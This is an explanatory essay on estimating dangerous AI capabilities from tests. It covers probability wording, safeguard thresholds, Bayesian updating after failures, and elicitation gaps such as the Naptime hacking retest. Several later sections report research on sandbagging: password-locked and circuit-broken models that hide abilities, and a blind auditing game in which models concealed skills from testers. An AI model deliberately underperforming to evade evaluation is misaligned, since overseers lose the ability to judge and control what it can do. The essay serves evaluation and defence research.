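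Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that people will follow it. In an online experiment with the American scale, readers' interpretations agreed with the official ranges 32% of the time when they saw only the words, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each word. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret "unlikely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, since readers' fear of the harm may change what they think the evaluator meant.

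The wording of a probability also draws attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability", although the two phrases conveyed equal chances. In a separate role-playing experiment, such positive phrases made people less likely to skip a precaution they needed. A warning about a capability may therefore work better as "a small probability that the model can" than as "unlikely to be able to".

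The IPCC scale calls both 0.1% and 5% "very unlikely", but the difference between them can matter a great deal when the harm is large. Numbers make that difference visible. The usual complaint is that they suggest more precision than anyone has, and it is true that no evaluator can tell 15% from 16%. Official judgements have used numbers since at least 1976, when the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main series of reports as an experiment. The CIA has published a history of that experiment.

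When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to words. A range works well for a quantity such as the model's success rate. For a claim that is either true or false, a range such as "5–25%" is harder to interpret and to score. A range is useful if five evaluators disagree, but printing all five numbers would be better. The evaluators should write down their numbers before talking to each other. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

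Adding "low confidence" to a probability can confuse readers. In the IPCC's system, confidence describes the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, and authors are not supposed to read it as a probability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It is still worth distinguishing a probability from the strength of the evidence behind it. If one evaluator gives 15% after hundreds of test runs and another gives 15% after reading about a similar model, a new test should usually move the second estimate more. The second evaluator can explain this directly by naming a result that would change the estimate and saying roughly how much it would change.

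### When safeguards are worth their cost

To decide what to do, people need to consider the costs as well as the probability. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit, and that a model with the capability would cause an expected harm of 20 units without them. For simplicity, assume that the safeguards prevent all of this harm and that a model without the capability does none. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected harm without safeguards is 20p units. The safeguards are worth using when 20p is greater than 1, or when p is above 5%.

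More generally, safeguards are worth using when p is greater than their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. If they prevent only half the harm, the threshold in the example rises to 10%. Two people can agree that the probability is 8% and still disagree about safeguards if one thinks the harm would be much worse. More testing of the model might not settle that disagreement.

Words can be too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a probability is on. On the IPCC scale, 1% and 30% are both "unlikely", but in this example the developer should add safeguards at 30% and not at 1%.

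A developer who gives a 15% probability should therefore treat the model as having the capability, as a precaution, while believing that it probably doesn't. If the developer did the same for 100 models, each with a probability of 15%, about 85 of them would lack the capability. Classifying those 85 as capable would still have been sound judgement, because the safeguards were worth having given the information available.

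For the same reason, outsiders can't work out the probability from the classification. They learn at most that the probability was above the developer's threshold, and they usually don't know what that threshold is. The same is true when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that originally tied stricter safeguards to specified levels of capability. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models were close to a threshold but it was unsure whether they had passed it. The models did well on most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it admits that its uncertainty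 left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A published probability might have helped, since other companies and governments could have compared it with their own thresholds.

### Should a high enough estimate count as crossing a line?

If safeguards make sense above some probability, a developer could announce that probability in advance. People argued about this on an online forum in 2024, after Anthropic estimated a chance of up to about 30% that three months of better elicitation would take its Claude 3 models past some of its "yellow lines", the warning levels in its tests. If a model crossed one, the company had to pause until it had safeguards ready or had designed a harder test.

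One participant, who wasn't particularly worried about Claude 3, asked what percentage Anthropic would treat as equivalent to crossing the line as a general rule. The policy already told testers to use close to the company's best elicitation methods, because someone who stole the model might get more out of it than a weak test would. If the company expected its methods to improve soon, it seemed reasonable to count some of that improvement now, giving less weight to gains further in the future.

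Someone who had contributed to the estimates replied that the yellow lines already included a safety margin. They came before the red lines, which left room for a further sixfold increase in effective training compute before a model became really dangerous. A pause would interrupt projects and move staff around who could instead be preparing safeguards or better tests. The contributor thought it reasonable to keep going more or less regardless of the probability, and expected the company to retest early if it found a much better elicitation method. The contributor also said that the estimates were meant to guide research, and that tying a pause to them would duplicate the yellow lines and distort the estimates.

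Distortion is a serious worry. If your colleagues' work stops at an estimate of 30% but not at 29%, you have a reason to arrive at 29%.

But a yes-or-no judgement creates the same temptation. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic changed its policy partly because declaring a threshold reached could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. So leaving probabilities out of the rule shifts the pressure to whoever decides whether the model has passed.

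The argument that pausing does harm supports a higher threshold, but it doesn't show that there should be none. If a pause does 10 units of harm and prevents the same harm of 20 units, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 50%. The safety margin doesn't justify ignoring the probability either. The margin needed depends on how much elicitation might improve, and a 95% chance of crossing the line within three months would suggest that most of the margin was gone.

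A developer could reduce the distortion by having one group make the estimates and another decide what to do about them. Under a similar ODNI principle, a preference for a particular policy must not influence intelligence analysts' judgements. Tying different responses to different probabilities would also help, because less would depend on any single cutoff. For example, a low probability could lead to an early retest, a somewhat higher one to safeguards, and only a much higher one to a pause.

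The exchange also raised the possibility that Anthropic had published a single percentage for two different questions. The contributor's estimate had included uncertainty about which yellow lines the company would use in its next round of testing, while other contributors might have been thinking of the current ones.

### What developers have to report

The European Commission released its code of practice on 10 July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can choose the format. The Commission's examples of acceptable formats include "probability: unlikely" and a percentage range. The first example doesn't attach a number to "unlikely", so the word could mean 3% to one developer and 40% to another.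 The estimate is also about harm, which depends on the model's users and safeguards as well as on what it can do.

The code has stricter requirements for the evidence behind the estimate. Developers must report how they elicited the model's abilities, what they assumed about its use, and what conditions would invalidate their case for safety. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer can know that accuracy only if its earlier assessments were specific enough to check.

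They must also update the report if they have reason to think something has seriously weakened their case for safety, such as more training, new tools, a larger running budget or better testing methods. They must normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. An estimate under the code is therefore valid only for a limited time, even if the model's weights stay the same.

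Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and the overall level of risk. Anthropic doesn't promise numerical probabilities in the announcement. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. They describe the policy's new threshold for AI research as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A developer could give a probability that its current model meets this threshold, but people would first have to agree on how to measure a year of progress.

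## How far should a failed test lower the probability?

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do a certain task, then tests the model and sees it fail. The failure should lower the 30% by an amount that depends on the test's detection probability, the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Software engineers use a similar figure for bugs. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) informally defines a program's "testability" as the probability that it will fail under test if it contains at least one fault.

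Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 30% chance of having an ability, and the test has a 60% chance of detecting the ability if it is present. Of 100 models that look the same to the evaluator, 30 would have the ability, and the test would reveal it in 18 and miss it in 12. The other 70 can't do the task, so they would fail too. Of the 82 failures, 12 would come from models that have the ability, so a failed test lowers the probability from 30% to 12/82, or about 15%.

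This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability before the test and d is the detection probability, the probability after a failure is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the model has the ability but fails the test. The denominator adds the chance that the model lacks the ability. The formula assumes that a model without the ability always fails, which is reasonable if the task rules out lucky guesses and memorised answers.

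Failing a weak test lowers the probability only slightly, from 30% to 26% if the detection probability is 20%. With a detection probability of 90%, a failure lowers it from 30% to 4%. To get below 1% with a single test, the evaluator would need a detection probability of almost 98%.

### When a second failure adds nothing

Suppose the evaluator runs a second test and the model fails again. If the second test has a 60% chance of revealing the ability regardless of the first result, it would catch about 7 of the 12 capable models that the first test missed. About 5 of the 75 models that fail both tests would then have the ability, so the probability falls to about 6%. But if the second test has the same flaw as the first, it misses the same 12 models, and the probability stays at 15% however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

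Most pairs of tests are somewhere in between. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that their methods catch 90% of abilities or only 30%. The average is 60%, so the first failure still gives a probability of 15%. A second failure with the same methods lowers it to about 10% instead of 6%, because if the model does have the ability, the first miss makes it more likely that the methods catch only 30%.

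Attempts by one team are seldom independent. The same people write all the prompts, with the same idea of how a model should approach the task, and they usually use the same agent software, token limit and automatic grader. If the software cuts the model off too early, fifty different prompts will all fail for that reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from hacking. In a benchmark's original set-up, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another group built better software around it, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Running more problems in the original set-up would have produced more failures without showing that better software could raise the success rate.

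A separate team helps, though probably less than the calculation for independent tests implies. Engineers once hoped to make very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program independently, so that one version would work when another failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that in experiments this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were harder for every team. If a model can be made to do a task only with an unusual trick, one team's failure to think of the trick is a reason to expect that the next team will miss it too.

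### The wreck in the searched area

People who look for lost ships and aircraft have used the same formula for decades. If they search a patch of seabed and find nothing, they lower the probability that the wreck is there, but not to zero, because they might have missed it, and they raise the probability for every other patch.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. After two years of failed searches, the French accident investigators asked a team of analysts for a map showing where the wreck was likely to be. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) explain how they made it. They sampled 75,000 possible locations and, for each failed search, multiplied each location's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there. They then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1.

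One of those searches used two ships to listen for the underwater beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. From earlier crashes, the analysts estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving, and that the equipment had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or broke independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they always survived or broke together, as they might if they were mounted side by side, it was 72%. The analysts weighted the second case three times as heavily as the first, which gave 77%. A patch of seabed with a 10% probability of containing the wreckage would therefore have fallen to 2.5% after the ships passed over it without hearing a beacon.

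The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed in the crash, so listening for longer would have made no difference. Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons and had also drawn a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a week of looking. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that this last search used a different technology and didn't rule out the area where the ships had listened.

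Stone and colleagues write that a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons would have been better. After each failure, an evaluator can likewise estimate together whether the model has the ability and whether the method works. The example with the 90% and 30% methods is a small calculation of this kind.

The analysts also allowed for the possibility that searches are less effective than they seem. They never used a detection probability above 90% for a sensor, because in their experience estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Aircraft had looked for floating debris and found none for almost six days, which the analysts thought unlikely if the search had worked as described. They put a 70% probability on the search having been ineffective for most of that time, for reasons they didn't know. If an evaluator thought a capability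 test was 70% likely to be ineffective, a failure could not lower a 30% probability that the model has the capability below 23%, even if the test was otherwise perfect.

They had more confidence in the sonar searches, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. Evaluators can make a similar check by planting an ability in a model, hiding it, and seeing whether their methods find it, as Greenblatt and Roger did with password-locked models.

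### What a hundred failed runs rule out

Because sampling is random, an evaluator will often run the same test many times. Suppose a model fails 100 times out of 100. If its success rate on each run were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A rate much above 3% would make 100 straight failures very surprising, so 3% serves as an upper limit. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three and use it for complications that haven't happened yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for n above 30.

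Success in later runs can still be likely under this limit. A model with a 3% success rate would succeed at least once in the next 100 runs about 95% of the time. Lowering the limit takes many more trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the exact version of the rule to false alarms by AI-text detectors, calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a false alarm to put the limit below 0.1%. The trials must be independent, and their number must be fixed in advance.

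The probability that the success rate is below 3% also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so the rule of three alone doesn't give it. Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure that the model can never do the task and spreads the other 30% over possible success rates. Two ways of spreading it might both look neutral. If the evaluator spreads it evenly from 0% to 100%, most of it falls on rates that would have produced a success almost at once, so 100 failures reduce the 30% to 0.4%. If the evaluator instead gives equal weight to each factor of ten between one in a million and one, the same failures reduce it only to 21%.

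Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions in this way. They recommend using whatever is known about the case and reporting the whole range of probabilities. Using an upper limit as the best estimate, out of caution, can distort later calculations. For example, a developer weighing the costs of safeguards for several risks might compare a 3% upper limit from a small test of one ability with a realistic estimate for another, and spend money on the wrong safeguard.

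More runs also do nothing about a bad set-up. Suppose the model, if it has the ability, succeeds 3% of the time with a suitable prompt and never with an unsuitable one, and that the evaluator's prompt has a 60% chance of being suitable. The detection probability after n runs is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.97^n). Starting from 30%, failures have this effect:

| Failed runs | Detection probability | Probability that the model has the ability |
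|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 57% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 15% |

The last 900 runs are almost worthless. The evaluator would learn much more by spending that money on ten different set-ups.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Of two prompts that failed to produce a dangerous answer, one might have had a 1-in-50 chance of producing it and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance, but a simple count of failures treats them alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each query's chance of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, to predict what will happen when people send a model far more queries than the evaluator did.

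Their method relies on a pattern in the highest of these probabilities. If q is a query's elicitation probability, they give it a score of −log(−log q). According to the statistics of extreme values, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should, at the top of the range, fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of working and the best of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 queries will work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

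Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had one model write 100,000 queries for each substance and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They then used small samples of queries to predict the highest probability in much larger ones. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the worse error for safety, and the predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

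The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when something fails. It depends on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. They think it would work over a larger range, but they haven't shown this.

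The method is also harder to use on unknown abilities. Most of the experiments measured the probability of an answer that the experimenters had already written down, which takes little compute but is impossible if nobody knows the answer, as with an undiscovered software flaw. The evaluator then has to sample many complete outputs and check each one. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, taking 100 samples per query, and 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any success. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. If every sample fails, the evaluator cannot fit a line. The method therefore suits a model that usually refuses but occasionally complies better than one attempting a long task that it has never completed.

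### Splitting a task into stages

For long tasks, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method, which estimates a low success rate by measuring each stage of the task separately. Suppose a task has four stages and the model has a 10% chance of getting through each. It will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts, which is too rare to measure directly. But an evaluator can start the model at the beginning of each stage, as though it had completed the earlier ones, measure each 10% with a modest number of runs, and multiply the results.

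Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete often enough to check the method's estimates. They ran each complete task and each stage 100 times. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the model got every stage right in the prescribed order, the true rate was outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, which is usually what people care about, the true rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks and below it for none. On a task about quantities of freon, for example, the model got the right answer 91% of the time, but the milestone estimate was 56%. The model could often reach the answer without passing through the milestones.

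Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks whose stages depend on one another, which should have favoured the method. Someone breaking into a computer network has many more routes to choose from.

Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare successes the method was designed for. On the one hard task, the model succeeded in 3 of 100 runs, and the milestone estimate was 0.1%. If the true rate is 3%, the estimate was thirty times too low, but three successes are too few to be sure.

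Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method, called expert best-of-N, for cases where the model can't complete even the separate stages. At each step the model writes several possible continuations, the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

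Choosing the first continuation still halves the estimate, even if the model would almost always have taken that step correctly by itself. Ten easy steps reduce it to less than 0.1%. In the experiments of Højmark and colleagues, the task of repeatedly doubling a number had a true success rate of 96% and an estimate of 0.4%. The hardest task had a true rate of 3% but a higher estimate, 0.8%. Each task had only three expert-guided runs, but more runs wouldn't fix this. A correction factor wouldn't either, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same estimate as a hard one while barely changing its success rate. The method can still show that a model has some of the skills a task requires, but its estimate shouldn't be used to calculate the probability that the model will fail.

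Even when the stages are right, the evaluator has to know what happens after a mistake. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a four-stage task, with ten runs from the start of each stage, and every run failed. They reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in one complete attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the same results to calculate how many tries at single stages a model could make with its chance of completing the task still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It could make at least 169 tries if every mistake sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

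The difference arises because a model that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs four in total. Real agents often keep at least some of their progress. For example, a hacker who has stolen a password still has it if the next step fails.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that a hidden common cause can make this calculation give too low a rate. Suppose a two-stage task depends on a single trick, and the model has a 10% chance of finding it at the start of each new session. If each stage is tested in a separate session, the model will pass each one 10% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives 1%. But a model that finds the trick gets through both stages, so the real rate for the whole task is 10%.

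### Can failures justify a strong denial?

A passed test is stronger evidence than a failed one, because nobody can try every prompt and tool. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. They say that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything the model can do, and that a model missing one part of a skill might pick it up from information it comes across while working.

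A failed test is evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless the test had no chance of detecting it. If the test had a 60% chance of detecting the ability in a model that has it, a failure divides the odds that the model has it by 2.5. With a 98% chance, a failure divides the odds by 50, which most people would call strong evidence. The main disagreement is about whether an evaluator could ever justify a figure like 98%.

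The chance that all the tests share an unnoticed flaw usually limits how far a series of failures can lower the probability. If the evaluator starts at 30% and thinks there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, the probability can't go below about 4%, however many tests the model fails. To get below 1%, the chance of a shared flaw has to be under 2.4%, and the evaluator would need good evidence about the test methods to justify a figure that low.

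A probability can also be low after a test because it was low beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini faced this problem with aircraft software, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculated that, for someone with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. Testing alone would therefore take a billion failure-free hours to support even odds of another billion. Anyone who wants a much stronger conclusion from a feasible test has to get most of their confidence from elsewhere, and should have a good reason for it.

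Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to assign an AI model a low probability before the test. If a model can't write a working ten-line program, an evaluator might give it a 0.1% chance of being able to attack an industrial plant. If the model then fails a test that would detect this ability 60% of the time, the probability falls to 0.04%. Nearly all of the evaluator's confidence that the model lacks the ability comes from its general weakness rather than from the failed test. This reason gets weaker as models improve, and it may not apply to the best current models at all.

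Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on how reliable anyone can show software to be depends on the system and the available evidence. They reject some engineers' reading of the 1993 paper as having set a fixed limit. They add that computers had since become fast enough to run enormous numbers of tests, so the main worry became whether the testing software, and the program that decides if a result is correct, could be trusted. Evaluators who can run an AI model a million times face much the same problem.

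Barnett and Thiergart do make an exception for misuse, where testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. Access to a version without safety training, and the ability to fine-tune it, can give testers that advantage. They lose it if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt it would hold against a nation state.

A model that might hide its abilities is a harder case, because all the tests can then share the same flaw. If the evaluator starts at 30% and gives a 5% chance that a capable model would fail every test on purpose, the probability can't drop below about 2%, however many tests the model fails. Fine-tuning the model on worked examples might bring the ability out anyway. Barnett and Thiergart object that people can only supply examples of things they already know how to do, which excludes, for example, finding a type of security flaw that no human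 has discovered.

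## How often do tests miss an ability that is there?

How much a failed test should count depends on the detection probability, which evaluators can't look up. They can estimate it directly by taking models that definitely have an ability and counting how often a test misses it. Researchers can be certain that a model has an ability if they hid it there themselves, or if a better test later reveals an ability that an earlier one missed.

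### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Greenblatt and Roger made their password-locked models by training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Researchers can use the password to see what the model can do, then measure how much of that ability they can recover without it.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, possibly because a model learns less from a single letter than from a whole solution. Fine-tuning on solutions from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

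Training on bad examples was a bigger problem than training on few. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got them wrong, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below what it could do with the password. Adding more such examples didn't help. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

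An evaluator who can't write good solutions but can recognise them may use reinforcement learning instead. This often worked too, as long as the locked model's visible answers were sometimes right. The results were worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it gave few correct answers to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for bringing out hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they found that prompting brought out some of these abilities, only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering failed. Le and colleagues also tested methods on eleven password-locked models, using school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the difference that the password made. Adding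 random noise, which other researchers had proposed, recovered at most 3%.

Steering also worked once Le and colleagues did it differently. Earlier attempts had pushed the model's internal activations by a fixed amount. They instead found a direction that separated honest runs from locked ones, measured where the honest runs lay along it, and set the activations to that value. If h is the list of activations, v is the direction (with length 1) and t is the honest value, they replaced h with:

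h − (h · v)v + tv

The middle term removes the current value along the direction, and the last term adds the honest one. This recovered 94% to 101% of the difference. When the activations in one model were moved gradually from the locked value to the honest one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then jumped. A tester who stopped halfway would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

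None of this worked against a stronger form of hiding. Le and colleagues took password-locked models and added circuit-breaking, training that diverts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. With the password, accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original. Without it, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy. Suppose a model can answer 90% of the questions but scores only 25% without the password, the same as guessing. Recovering 19% of the lost accuracy would raise its score to about 37%, and an evaluator looking for at least 50% would still record a failure.

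### A blind trial

In these experiments, the people trying to recover an ability knew it existed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial by researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The other team estimated the probability that each model was hiding something. They spent up to 160 person-hours testing without training the models, then up to 80 more with training allowed.

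| Model | Hiding an ability? | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Their probabilities may exaggerate how sure they were, because the rules required a probability of at least 90% for every model that was hiding something and at most 50% for every other model. Taylor and colleagues think this requirement probably influenced the probabilities.

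Prompting misled the testers. Cedar's makers had trained it to copy a weaker model's answers, and new prompts improved its scores less than they improved those of some honest models. Fine-tuning on one correct solution worked much better, and raised Cedar's scores above those it got with the password. It would probably have exposed Oak too, but the testers ran out of time before they reached the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on those puzzles rose by 35 percentage points. A team may not get to use its best method, so its chance of finding an ability is lower than the chance that the method would work.

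The password improved Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning did more than undo the hiding. Fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab wasn't hiding anything. That gain was a false alarm for testers looking for concealment, but it does show what Baobab can do after a little fine-tuning.

### Do planted abilities resemble natural ones?

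Greenblatt and Roger used planted abilities because they knew of only a few natural cases. They warn that natural ones may be harder to bring out, since a real ability may depend on the context in complicated ways, while a password lock can be a simple switch. They had also trained most of their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the good answers easier to bring out. Small models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, although the number was still small.

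The experiments may make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. They may also make prompting look less effective, because the team that made Cedar was trying to defeat the testers, whereas many abilities that arise naturally need only a better prompt, as GPT-3's arithmetic did.

The experiments are also similar to one another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes instructing a model to underperform and training it with a password as two standard ways of making it do so. That study uses the instructions and locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, and Le and colleagues tested some of the same models. A method that works on one kind of lock may not work on another. Le and colleagues found a steering direction that undid an instruction to answer wrongly, but it recovered about 0% when they applied it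 to password-locked models.

Even with eleven successes out of eleven, the method's miss rate is uncertain. If the models were independent, a method that missed 24% of hidden abilities would still have about a 5% chance of finding all eleven. But they all had the same kind of lock, so they weren't independent, and the true miss rate for other kinds of hiding could be much higher.

Password locks also can't show how much a model gains from tools or a larger budget. Some of the largest known misses have come from testing models without the right tools or with too small a budget.

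### How GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.05 to 1.00

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that includes finding and exploiting flaws in how programs handle memory. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model reads a program and has to write an input that overruns a block of memory, so that the program prints a score it could never print in normal use. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1.

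Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model had to reply with nothing but the answer, so it couldn't write out any reasoning. They built a set-up called Naptime, in which a model could reason at length, look around the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. Software checked each attempt, so the model could make many attempts without a person having to judge them. These were the average scores:

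| Set-up | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's test and got slightly lower scores than Meta had, so the later gains probably didn't come from OpenAI improving the models in the meantime.

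With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 when given twenty attempts. All the successes were partial ones, worth half a point, which a model could get by chance if it wrote an input of the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected that more attempts would never raise the average much above 0.5. With tools and room to reason, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and reached a perfect score by the tenth.

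GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand noticed that smaller models had trouble using several tools in a row without a mistake. Part of the failure may also have been the testers' fault, because the prompt didn't mention that the model had to find and exploit a flaw. Adding a sentence about this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts, and Glazunov and Brand expected it to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too.

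Glazunov and Brand also retested a second group of challenges, in which the model had to make a program crash. The top score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76, but some of the programs could be crashed through an unintended shortcut. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's best score was 0.55. The original test also failed to detect some crashes. When GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt with Meta's prompt and no shortcut, a more reliable crash detector raised its score from 0.12 to 0.26, which means the original detector had missed more than half of its successes.

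Meta had concluded that language models were far from doing well on its benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt real hacking and defence in their present state. The retest refuted the first claim for buffer overflows. It didn't test the second, because every challenge was a small program with a flaw in it, while a real attacker has to work out where to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed to improve substantially before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work.

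AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* takes the same view. It accepts that the model had no dangerous hacking ability but says Meta was wrong to infer this from low benchmark scores.

The retest showed that three of the four models could score at least 0.5 on the buffer-overflow tests, counting Gemini 1.5 Flash with the extra sentence. Meta's set-up would have missed all three, even with 20 attempts. Its probability of detecting this ability was close to zero, so a model's failure was almost no evidence that it lacked the ability.

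### Two scores for one model

RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with and 1 matches a human expert's. AI Lab Watch compares two results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same four tasks. Anthropic got 0.21, while METR, the independent testing organisation that created RE-Bench, had earlier got 0.51.

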